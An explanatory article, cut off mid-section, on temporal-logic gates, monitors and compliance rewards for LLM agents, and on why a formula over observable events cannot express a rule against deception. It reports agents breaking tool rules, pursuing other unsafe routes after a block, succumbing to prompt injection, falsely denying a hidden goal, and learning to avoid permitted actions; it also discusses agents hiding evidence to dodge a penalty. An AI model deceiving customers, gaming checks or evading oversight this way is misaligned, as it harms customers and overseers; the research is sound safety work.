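ContrAgent, the gate in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks rules in LTLf. Two of the paper's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the software grew out of that company's open-source gate. In the paper's example, a refund needs an earlier approval and may not exceed 42 dollars:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

Suppose the approval has arrived and the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars.

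1. **Predicates.** The gate tests the proposed call. *Refund* is true and *amount ≤ 42* is false. These are fixed tests on the call and the session record, and no language model takes part.
2. **Automaton step.** The approval has already settled the first half of the rule, so only the second half remains. The gate advances that half by one step, and the proposed call makes it false.
3. **Verdict.** The call would violate the rule for good, so the gate blocks it before any money moves.
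4. **Message.** The agent receives the name of the rule, a short explanation and, where possible, a replacement or a next step. For a refund without approval, the paper's sample message is "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first".

The gate then deletes the blocked call from its trace. Otherwise, the "always" formula would stay false for the rest of the conversation, and the gate would have to block even a proper refund of 40 dollars.

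Blocking alone can't enforce the receipt rule. If the rule requires the agent to send the receipt in its next action, ContrAgent tells the agent to send it and rejects any other call. If the rule allows the agent to send the receipt at any later time, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if it still doesn't send the receipt.

### Rules with and without "before"

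Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a simpler language in *AGENTSPEC*. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The trigger is a proposed transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model re-examine its plan.

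The language has no "until" or "eventually" operator. A condition can check the whole run so far, but someone has to program that check. The "before" in the confirmation rule would therefore be implemented in ordinary code, where someone reading the rule wouldn't see it.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe instructions fell only from 59% to 54%. A coding agent given risky instructions tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. The researchers inspected these and judged 58 harmless. Most of the 89 unflagged programs didn't contain the flaw the agent had been told to include. In eight traffic scenarios, a self-driving system with the rules always obeyed the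 law.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, which made the task easier. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for the coding agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rule language includes "before" and "after". Under one of its rules, the agent must have found the customer's ID by email before it opens an order, and that ID must belong to the order's owner.

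Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. With open-weight models, the solver can check a call while the model is still generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate different words. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so for those models Agent-C rejects whole calls and requests new ones.

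The table gives results for the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Conformance is compliance with the rules for using tools. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes while following those rules.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

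The gate allows only calls that comply with its rules, so perfect conformance to those rules follows from the design. The rise in utility is more interesting, because a gate might be expected to hinder the agent. Part of the rise may come from how utility is defined. If an agent used to reach the right result by breaking a rule and now reaches it without doing so, utility rises even though the agent completes no more tasks.

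One test case shows why a shop might want a gate even for a strong model. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt and still tried to pay the PayPal account. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the customer to a human.

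The formula for this rule is less strict than the English version because it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A separate check has to confirm that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

### What a gate costs in completed tasks

ContrAgent's main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, such as a bank and a library. In some tasks the customer requests something that the organisation's procedures allow, and in others something they forbid. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it doesn't carry out.

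| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model achieved safety largely by refusing things that the procedures allowed. This problem grew with the number of rules. With the procedures in the prompt, success fell from 87% on tasks with one or two constraints to 18% on tasks with ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may cope better with long procedures. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success still fell to 68%, because a gate doesn't make the agent more capable.

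SOPBench suits a gate unusually well because it supplies its procedures in structured form, so nobody had to translate vague sentences into formulas. Even so, when the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 models had done something forbidden, the same rules caught only about 75% of the runs. The paper attributes the misses to requirements that its rules don't cover. For 19 of the 23 models, the rules wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs.

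*NOMOS* (2026) compares a gate compiled from written rules with a second language model that reads the dialogue before each decision. The two didn't differ significantly in task success, though the second model was called 347 times during the runs and the gate used no model calls. When a locally run model did the judging, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate. This difference matters to a shop that would run the judge locally to avoid sending its customers' conversations to another company.

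How well a gate works depends largely on what the agent does after an action is blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe ways to reach their goals. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding rests on a single study.

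Recorded runs can't reveal this problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays such runs to assess the monitor's quality separately from the agent's reaction to it. This works well for comparing monitors, but a shop also needs to know how the agent reacts.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured how seven models reacted to each of two kinds of gate, using twelve procedures built from artificial arithmetic tools. The first gate blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but allows the call if the agent repeats it unchanged. The second ends the run once the agent has broken the same rule three times.

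The first gate raised average compliance for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and slightly lowered it for the other two. The second gate left three models less compliant than they were with no gate, because an agent has no chance to recover when its run ends early. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping can also do harm. If the gate ends a conversation after the agent has cancelled an order but before it has issued the refund, the customer is left without the goods or the money.

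### Violations in successful runs

Gates can also score finished runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies 37 rules to 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, covering three domains and four models. It includes only rules a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls.

Claude 3.7 reached the correct final database in all four attempts on 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. Most of this corrupt success is due to one rule, present in all three domains, that forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97 to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, Claude completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains all four times without a violation, which is fairly close to the range for success alone.

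Other violations in the same data were more serious. In 46% of its successful runs in the telecom domain, o4-mini acted before it had looked up the customer's data usage.

### What a gate on tool calls misses

ContrAgent's misses follow a pattern that is clearest in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email. In a replay of recorded attacks, ContrAgent cut the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and some of these attacks worked through the agent's reply to the user. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

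The paper also tests whether ContrAgent can detect unsafe behaviour in R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents at work. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. The paper describes the unsafe records it missed as "semantic rather than procedural".

For the refund agent, these are the cases in which what it tells the customer causes the harm. If the agent wrongly says that an order is too old for a refund, and so doesn't issue one, the gate has no refund call to block.

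### From a compliance score to a reward

A gate leaves the model unchanged, so the agent may keep proposing the same forbidden calls. Elkoussy and Perez also use their checker for training. (Perez works at Bpifrance, a French public investment bank.) Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose the shop gives the confirmation rule a weight of 3, and the receipt rule and a rule about looking up the order a weight of 1 each. An agent that breaks only the confirmation rule scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

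The rules in the experiment fall into six layers:

- the choice of tool at each branch of the procedure
- arguments that come directly from the prompt
- the overall order of calls
- the order within pairs of calls
- the number of calls to each tool
- exact arguments, including values computed from earlier results

The two layers on order and the layer on the number of calls account for about 73% of the weight. Exact arguments get little weight because one early arithmetic mistake would make all the later arguments wrong too. The rules on required calls prevent an agent from scoring well by doing nothing.

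The training reward is half compliance, a quarter correctness of the answer and a quarter closeness to a reference run. Closeness is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the weighted total of the changes needed to turn the agent's run into the reference run. A missing, extra or different call adds 1 to d, and a call with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

If the refund agent's request for confirmation is a tool call, a run that is correct except that it skips this call scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.54, while a run that includes it scores 1.

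Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 examples from 15 simplified procedures. They used a method that scores each run against other runs on the same task.

| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures left out of training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 8% | 46% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23% | 62% |
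| Full benchmark | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13% | 57% |

On the full benchmark, training cut the average number of tool calls from about 50 to 9. The untrained model had been repeating steps without making progress. The gains on new procedures and new names suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of calls, although it still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

This comparison doesn't show how much the temporal rules contributed, because the reward also depended on correct answers and closeness to the reference run. Training on correct answers alone might have produced some of the same improvement.

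The rules also came from the reference runs, so "compliance" here means following one procedure. That is reasonable when the task is to carry out a fixed procedure, but in customer service it would have the same problem as the reward machine that accepts only one plan.

### Penalising the step that broke the rule

Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score applies to a whole run, while *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes the specific action that breaks a rule. A program checks every action against hand-written rules. It subtracts reward from the words that make up a forbidden call and adds reward to an action that meets a pending obligation. A separate reward for the outcome still applies to the whole run.

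In the refund example, the agent would lose reward for making the unconfirmed refund call and gain reward for asking the question before a proper refund. Unlike a flat bonus for every question, this credit doesn't encourage the agent to keep asking, as long as the program treats the obligation as met after the first answer.

Agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome learned to do nothing, and their success fell to zero in every training run. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". They also found that agents learned to comply and succeed reliably only when they had both credit for good actions and a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour. Without these examples, an agent might never ask for confirmation and so never earn the credit for asking.

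On simplified administration and customer-service tasks, the full method raised the share of runs without a violation from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and success remained high. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way made 0.66 harmful moves per run, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on outcomes. It also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it wasn't avoiding harm simply by doing less.

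But both models solved only about one TerminalBench task in ten, which is too few to show whether a capable agent would solve fewer tasks when following the rules. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a stronger model.

### Learning from blocked calls

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026), of Corners Co., trains a Qwen3-8B agent on the verdicts of the gate from *NOMOS*, which Yu developed with two co-authors. The tasks come from AgentDojo's banking, travel and office suites, with prompt injections. The gate's rules forbid, for example, booking a hotel that the user hasn't named.

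The reward for a run is

r = u − λv,

where u is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of calls that the gate would deny, and λ is the penalty per call. Yu doesn't train on this number directly but uses its two parts to sort the agent's own runs. Only whether v is zero matters for the sorting, so λ needs no value.

In the first stage, Yu trains the model to imitate its own runs that succeeded without violations. In the second, Yu uses pairs of runs on the same task and trains the model to make the preferred run more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred run succeeds without violations, while the rejected run contains a violation and is cut off just after the first denied call. In a refund version, the rejected run would end with the unconfirmed refund, so the agent's later actions wouldn't affect training.

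To test whether the verdicts caused the difference, Yu kept the preferred runs the same and varied how the rejected runs were chosen. The last column gives results on tasks left out of training, with the gate switched off.

| Source of rejected runs | Rejected runs with a violation | Test runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.2% |
| First stage only | – | 28.8% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
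| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Runs with a call the gate would deny | 100% | 10.3% |

The trained agent committed fewer violations when the rejected runs contained more of them. This is good evidence that the agent learned something from the gate's verdicts that it didn't learn from ordinary failures. Where the rejected run is cut may also matter. With a cut at a random point, 16.9% of test runs had a violation, compared with 9.2% for the matching training run with the cut at the denied call, but the difference could be due to chance.

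The share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 35.5% to 39.9%. But in the travel suite, it fell from 33% to 17% in the run that Yu analysed in detail. Both travel test tasks that required a change needed a calendar entry, which the trained agent had stopped making. In banking, permitted transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. So the agent partly learned to avoid the tools that the rules restrict, instead of learning when it may use them.

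Yu also compared 41 situations in two versions, one in which a call was permitted and one in which it was forbidden. Training cut the rate of forbidden calls from 56% to zero and raised the rate of permitted calls slightly, from 20% to 24%. The trained agent seems to distinguish permitted from forbidden calls only for payments and emails, since it made none of the permitted hotel bookings or calendar entries.

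The gate's own mistakes contributed. In 26 of the 71 successful training runs that it marked as violations, it had blocked a change the user had asked for. Yu recommends first replaying the untrained agent's runs to check that the gate doesn't block any requested changes.

Avoidance was most extreme on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where Yu used hand-written rules. After training on pairs, the agent made no changes to the database in 60 conversations, so it had no violations. Its pass rate fell from 40.0% before this stage to 31.7%. It could still pass some tests because they require no changes.

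Yu advises keeping the gate after training. It then had to step in during 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% before.

### Testing agents with the rules that trained them

In all three training studies, the checker that supplied the reward also measured compliance afterwards, so neither the training nor the test will reveal what a rule leaves out. For instance, Yu's gate allows payments to anyone already in the account's history, so a payment to such a person doesn't count as a violation even when an attacker gets the agent to make it.

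AgentDojo provides a partly independent check in Yu's study, because it records separately whether an attack reached its goal, and the main method didn't use this information in training. The share of successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. However, Yu wrote some of the rules with these attacks in mind, so the gate might do worse against attacks Yu hadn't anticipated.

Another check is to leave some rules out of training. When Yu trained only on banking and travel, violations in the office suite still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Most of the improvement was in sending emails and making calendar entries, which the travel suite also includes. Results were mixed for tools found only in the office suite, where file deletions that broke the rules rose from 3.9% to 8.3% of runs.

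The models in these compliance experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. None of the three studies comes from a frontier developer, and none reports that a frontier developer uses such rewards. Elkoussy and Perez say it is unclear whether their reward would still work on larger models, which know more and so may be more inclined to answer from memory than to follow the procedure. ContrAgent's developers haven't yet used their rules for training but plan to turn them into reward machines.

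## Why a rule against deception does not fit a formula over events

The rule "the agent never deceives the customer" covers what the agent tells customers, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check. Its formula would be G¬deceives, and the labelling function would have to determine when *deceives* is true. Philosophers have long tried to define deception, and their definitions depend on what people believe and intend.

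### What counts as lying or deceiving

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. The statement can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is elsewhere, but by chance the comrade is there. The prisoner has still lied, and he would have lied even if nobody had believed him.

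On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so a failed attempt does not count. Deceiving someone does not require lying. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

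Philosophers dispute nearly every condition in these definitions. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that a liar asserts something without believing it, while thinking that the circumstances entitle the hearer to take the assertion as sincere. They therefore considered lying a breach of faith. Their account of deception is much wider. It includes allowing someone to keep a false belief or preventing someone from gaining a true one, even unintentionally. Thomas Carson argues that a lie needs no intention to deceive. His example is a student who denies cheating to a dean who punishes only those who confess. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes the denial.

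Whether a false statement is an honest error also depends on what the speaker believes. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, calls an announcement truthful if the speaker believes it, lying if the speaker believes the opposite, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither. By this definition, someone who sincerely passes on a mistake makes a truthful announcement, even though it is false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly separates error and accidental misleading by AI from lying and deceiving.

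Some definitions of deception made for AI leave out intention. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and co-authors, counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, defines deception by whether the system's signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system.

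| Definition | Speaker's belief | Speaker's intention | Hearer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, traditional | the statement is false | that the hearer believe the statement | no condition |
| Lying, Chisholm and Feehan | the statement is false or not true, and the hearer may justifiably take it as sincere | none to deceive, strictly speaking | no condition |
| Lying, Carson | the statement is false or probably false, or at least not believed true | none to deceive, but the speaker vouches for the statement | no condition |
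| Deceiving, traditional | what the hearer comes to believe is false | to cause that belief | becomes false |
| Deceiving, Chisholm and Feehan | no condition | no condition | a false belief gained or kept, or a true one lost or missed |
| AI deception, Park and co-authors | no condition | no condition, but the false beliefs systematically promote some outcome | becomes false |
| Honest error | the statement is true | none to deceive | may become false |

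Every definition in the table includes a condition on what someone believes or intends. The refund agent's log contains messages, tool calls and database entries, but no beliefs or intentions.

### One reply with two explanations

Suppose the shop's rules allow customers to return sale items only if they are faulty. A customer wants to return a faulty kettle bought in the sale.

| Step | Event | Propositions that are true |
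|---|---|---|
| 0 | customer asks to return the faulty kettle | *return_request* |
| 1 | agent looks up the returns rules | *lookup* |
| 2 | agent writes that the kettle can't be returned | *refusal*, *false_statement* |
| 3 | customer writes "OK, never mind" and the chat closes | *close* |

The table describes two runs. In one, the agent overlooked the words "unless they are faulty". In the other, it understood the exception but refused anyway to avoid paying a refund, perhaps because its training had rewarded low refund costs. The labelling function can compare the reply with the rules and mark it as false, but it gives the same label in both runs.

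The argument from this example has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A formula's verdict on a run depends only on the labelled trace, meaning the propositions that are true at each step.
2. Two runs can have the same observable trace although the agent deceives the customer in only one of them.
3. Therefore no formula over observable events is true of exactly the runs without deception.

Two runs can contain the same observable events even though only one involves deception. An event is observable here if the messages, tool calls and database contents determine whether it happened. A formula over these events must treat both runs alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

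The first premise follows from how LTL assigns truth to formulas, and it also holds for more powerful languages. Plain LTL couldn't compare the number of refunds with the number of confirmations, but adding a counter solved that problem. A more powerful language doesn't help with the kettle, because first-order logic, a reward machine and any program would all receive the same input for both runs. A reward machine would also give both runs the same reward, so training would treat the lie and the mistake alike. The premise assumes that the rule is applied to one run at a time, whereas some logics compare runs.

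The word "exactly" in the conclusion also matters, because a formula could prevent every deceptive message by forbidding the agent from sending any messages, including useful ones.

### Can identical traces hide different motives?

The second premise is easy to accept when the agent is a person, but it faces a technical objection when the agent is a language model. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the state of a standard language model with fixed parameters is determined by the tokens (pieces of text) it has processed so far. If the trace records every token, including any hidden reasoning, then the same agent cannot have misread the exception in one run and understood it in the other.

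So the two kettle runs have to come from different agents, such as the versions before and after a round of training. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pair of this kind. Two specially trained models both deny having a certain hidden goal, and the denial is true for one model and a lie for the other.

A rule used in training has to work for every version of the agent that training produces. For one fixed agent and runs of limited length, a formula could in theory list every transcript in which that agent lies, but it would be astronomically long, and someone would first have to identify those transcripts. The next training update could then make the list wrong.

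Whether the agent has deceived a customer depends partly on what the customer believes, so two exchanges can differ in this even when the agent and the messages are the same. Suppose one customer believes the refusal, while another knows about the exception but doesn't think a cheap kettle is worth an argument. Both write "OK, never mind", but the agent has deceived only the first.

A trace can also look deceptive when no deceit produced it. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. With fair coins, a quarter of its outputs are plans to trade and conceal it. A scheming system could produce the same output, but the coin-tossing system does not select concealment for its effect on anyone.

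A more basic doubt is whether language models have beliefs and intentions at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. On this view, the two kettle agents differ in how they would act in other situations. If the customer quoted the exception, the agent that misread the rules would probably correct itself, while the other might look for a new excuse. If returns cost the shop nothing, the first agent would still refuse, but the second would have no reason to. These differences don't appear in the trace of the original conversation, so the second premise doesn't need a rich theory of machine minds.

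Smith and colleagues add that the question may have no single right answer for current models, because researchers are unsure about the models' beliefs and goals. If there is no fact about why an agent refused, the two runs can't differ in that respect. But in that case a rule against intentional deception has no definite meaning either, so the shop still has no formula for the rule.

### Adding belief and intention as propositions

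The simplest reply is to extend the vocabulary. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compares formal definitions of lying with the conditions that most philosophers accept. The one that fits best comes from Sakama and co-authors:

C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p.

In one definition of lying that Heidenreich reviews, agent i communicates p to j, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. The other two definitions have weaker requirements for intention. One requires only that the speaker intend to seem sincere, and the other leaves out the hearer.

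A shop could treat the three parts as atomic propositions and require that they never be true together. The argument still holds, because only the first part is an observable event. The labelling function must now determine what the agent believes and intends, which is the same difficulty in a different place. Even logics built to model deception often cover only belief. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves intention out, and *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) notes that logics with only belief operators do not model intention.

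These labels are harder to get right than *confirm*, where the main problem was wording. Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles, all of which could arise with a refund agent.

The agent may be acting on a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. An agent whose training rewarded low refund costs may refuse refunds on sale items out of habit.

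A model that says something false may also be playing a role. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. The model lied, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was so hard to persuade otherwise that Smith and colleagues think its belief may really have changed. If a shop's prompt wrongly states that all sales are final, the agent may likewise repeat this in good faith.

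Hollinsworth and colleagues choose a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false. They call it contextual if the transcript alone is enough to show that belief, for example because a tool has just returned the opposite. Otherwise they call it introspective, and showing the belief requires questioning the model outside that transcript or knowing how it was trained. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations, trained mainly on contextual cases, also detected introspective ones, including the false denial of the hidden goal.

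So a labeller with access to the agent's internals may succeed where one that reads only transcripts can't. But these classifiers don't test for deceptive intent or misleading truths. The contextual test also assumes that the agent reads competently. It would count the kettle refusal as a knowing falsehood in both runs, because both agents had looked up the text containing the exception, even though one of them missed it.

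### Forbidding every false statement

The shop could avoid the question of belief by adopting the rule G¬false_statement. A program or a member of staff can check each reply's claims about the shop's returns rules against the text of those rules.

An agent would break this rule by making an honest mistake, but not by misleading someone with a true statement. It could tell the customer with the faulty kettle, "We don't take back sale items when customers change their minds." That is true, but it leaves the customer believing that the kettle can't be returned. Sartre's prisoner would also comply with the rule, because the statement he meant as a lie happened to be true.

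A formula that flags false statements can give very different results from a rule against deception. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 replies about returns include 30 honest mistakes, 10 deliberate falsehoods and 15 true statements meant to mislead. The formula flags the 40 false replies, three quarters of which are honest mistakes, and misses 15 of the 25 deceptive replies.

As with unconfirmed refunds, a very large penalty can backfire, because an agent that sometimes misreads the rules may do better by not answering any questions about returns.

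A shop may still have good reason to want a rule about falsehoods, because customers lose the same money whether the agent lied or misread. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a standard against negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, instead of one against statements the system knows to be false. The agent could see the exception in both kettle runs, so the shop could reasonably call both refusals negligent. This rule is useful, and staff could often apply it from the transcript, but it doesn't distinguish a careless agent from a dishonest one.

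### Leaving intention out of the definition

If deception is defined without intention, as in the two AI surveys, labelling it doesn't require knowing why the agent refused. It still requires knowing what the customer came to believe, which the trace may not reveal, as the two customers who wrote "OK, never mind" show. Asking each customer afterwards would help, although a deceived customer will often report only that the agent explained everything clearly.

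Researchers can estimate such beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure of deception called belief misalignment and reports that it correlates more strongly with human judgements than four earlier measures. Training against it significantly reduced deception. This suggests the measure is useful as a training signal, but it depends on an estimate of a belief, which again comes from a labeller.

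The word "systematically" in the definition by Park and co-authors causes a separate problem, because a single mistake doesn't show whether an agent's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose half of all return requests are valid. One agent wrongly refuses 4% of valid requests and wrongly accepts 4% of invalid ones. Another wrongly refuses 8% of valid requests and never accepts an invalid one. Both agents make mistakes at the same rate, and a wrong refusal could come from either, but all of the second agent's mistakes save the shop money.

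Shkolnikov uses a similar comparison to test for deceit. A model that traded on inside information can protect its gains by denying it, while a model that did not trade gets no such advantage from claiming that it did. If the model prefers the falsehood only in the first case, that is evidence that the advantage affects its choice. Seeing this pattern takes more than one run.

### Inferring intention from evidence, as courts do

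Courts can't observe intentions either, but they convict people of fraud based on what the defendant knew, stood to gain and did. A shop can judge its agent the same way.

Suppose the agent writes "faulty, eligible for return" in an internal note and then tells the customer that the kettle can't be returned. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a stated belief as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. The shop could forbid this pattern with

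G(note_eligible → G¬refusal).

The argument doesn't apply to this formula because both propositions are observable, and the formula catches some real deception. Using the same invented figures, suppose such a note comes before 6 of the 10 deliberate falsehoods and 1 of the 30 honest mistakes, in which the agent reread the rules and overlooked the exception the second time. The formula then flags seven replies, six of them deliberate falsehoods. It misses the other four deliberate falsehoods and all the misleading truths.

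A model's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence. When a model plainly writes that it intends to deceive, Smith and colleagues consider the label of deception generally unambiguous. They don't treat the absence of such a statement as proof of honesty, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and future models may deceive without writing anything down.

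The law defines fraud separately from the evidence used to prove it, so someone who keeps no notes can still commit fraud. If the formula about notes were itself the rule against deception, an agent could comply by no longer writing notes and still mislead customers. A court can also consider kinds of evidence that nobody thought of when the law was written, whereas a formula covers only the patterns its author listed.

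The difference matters most in training. With a penalty for the pattern, the agent can improve its reward either by no longer deceiving customers or by no longer leaving notes, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. If the shop uses the pattern only to choose conversations for staff to investigate, the agent gets no direct reward for hiding the evidence.

### Other norms about states of mind

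The same test works for other norms. If two cases have the same observable trace and differ only in what someone believes or intends, but only one violates the norm, then no formula over observable events states the norm exactly.

A formula over events can't express a requirement that an agent make a sincere effort. Suppose a customer asks the agent to find a lost parcel, and the agent tries three plausible searches without success. It may have been trying to find the parcel, or it may have chosen search terms that it expected to fail because a lost parcel would mean a refund. The events are the same in both cases, so the shop can use a formula to require three searches, but not to require that the agent intend them to succeed.

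A rule requiring good faith has a similar problem. Two agents can negotiate a partial refund with the same offers in the same order when only one was ever willing to go higher, and a formula over those events gives the same result for both. Promises are easier to separate into a part about intention and a part about events. Whether the agent intends to send a receipt when it promises one depends on its state of mind, while the duty to keep the promise is the response pattern G(promise → F receipt).

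Whether a formula can rule out manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. An agent can truthfully write "Only two left in stock" either to inform customers or to rush them. If the motive makes the difference, the argument about deception applies in full. But a shop may also object to particular tactics whatever the motive, such as repeating an offer after the customer has declined it. It can forbid those with a formula, but an agent that wants to manipulate customers can then look for tactics the formula doesn't cover.

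The argument doesn't apply to a duty to disclose a listed fact. Suppose the agent must mention the exception for faulty goods before it closes any chat about a return:

G(return_request → (¬close W exception_stated)).

Both kettle runs violate this rule when the chat closes, and both verdicts are right because a careless agent has the same duty as a dishonest one. The labeller has to interpret a message, but not work out why the agent wrote it. Even silence can count as an observable event when a convention gives it a fixed meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a Californian case in which a prospective juror didn't raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

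A disclosure rule can also prevent some deception. A customer who has just read that faulty sale items can be returned is harder to mislead about returning a faulty kettle. But the shop has to specify in advance which fact to disclose. If the rule is "tell the customer everything you know about the fault", compliance depends on what the agent knows, and two runs with the same messages can again deserve different verdicts.

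## Logics that compare runs or describe beliefs

The two kettle agents produced the same events, so no formula over a single run could distinguish the dishonest one from the careless one. Richer formalisms use additional information. Some compare the run with other runs, some describe what people believe, and causal games model what an agent would have done in different circumstances. A shop that wants to use them first has to obtain this information.

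### Rules about pairs of runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of traces taken together. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, credits Clarkson and Schneider with coining the term in 2008. The classic example, noninterference, dates from 1982 and requires that an observer with low security clearance see exactly what they would have seen if a user with high clearance had done nothing.

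For the refund agent, the rule might be that its answers to one customer, Ana, must not depend on the data of another customer, Ben. Suppose Ana asks how long her refund will take and the agent answers "five days". One agent gives everybody that answer, while another says "five days" if Ben has an open payment dispute with the shop and "two days" otherwise. Ben's dispute is open today, so both agents produce the same run. To tell them apart, the shop has to see how each would answer if Ben had no dispute. Unlike in the kettle example, the missing information is an ordinary event, but it belongs to a different run.

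HyperLTL, which dates from 2014, extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. ∀π means "for every trace π", ∃π means "for some trace π", and a_π means that a is true at the current step of π. Finkbeiner gives this formula for observational determinism, a form of noninterference:

∀π ∀π′ ((l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)).

Here l is the input that the observer may know, o is the output, and ↔ means "has the same truth value as". If two runs start with the same public input, their outputs must agree at every step. The formula doesn't include the secret input, so it has to hold no matter how the secrets differ.

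In a conversation, new input arrives at every step, so the refund rule needs a different form:

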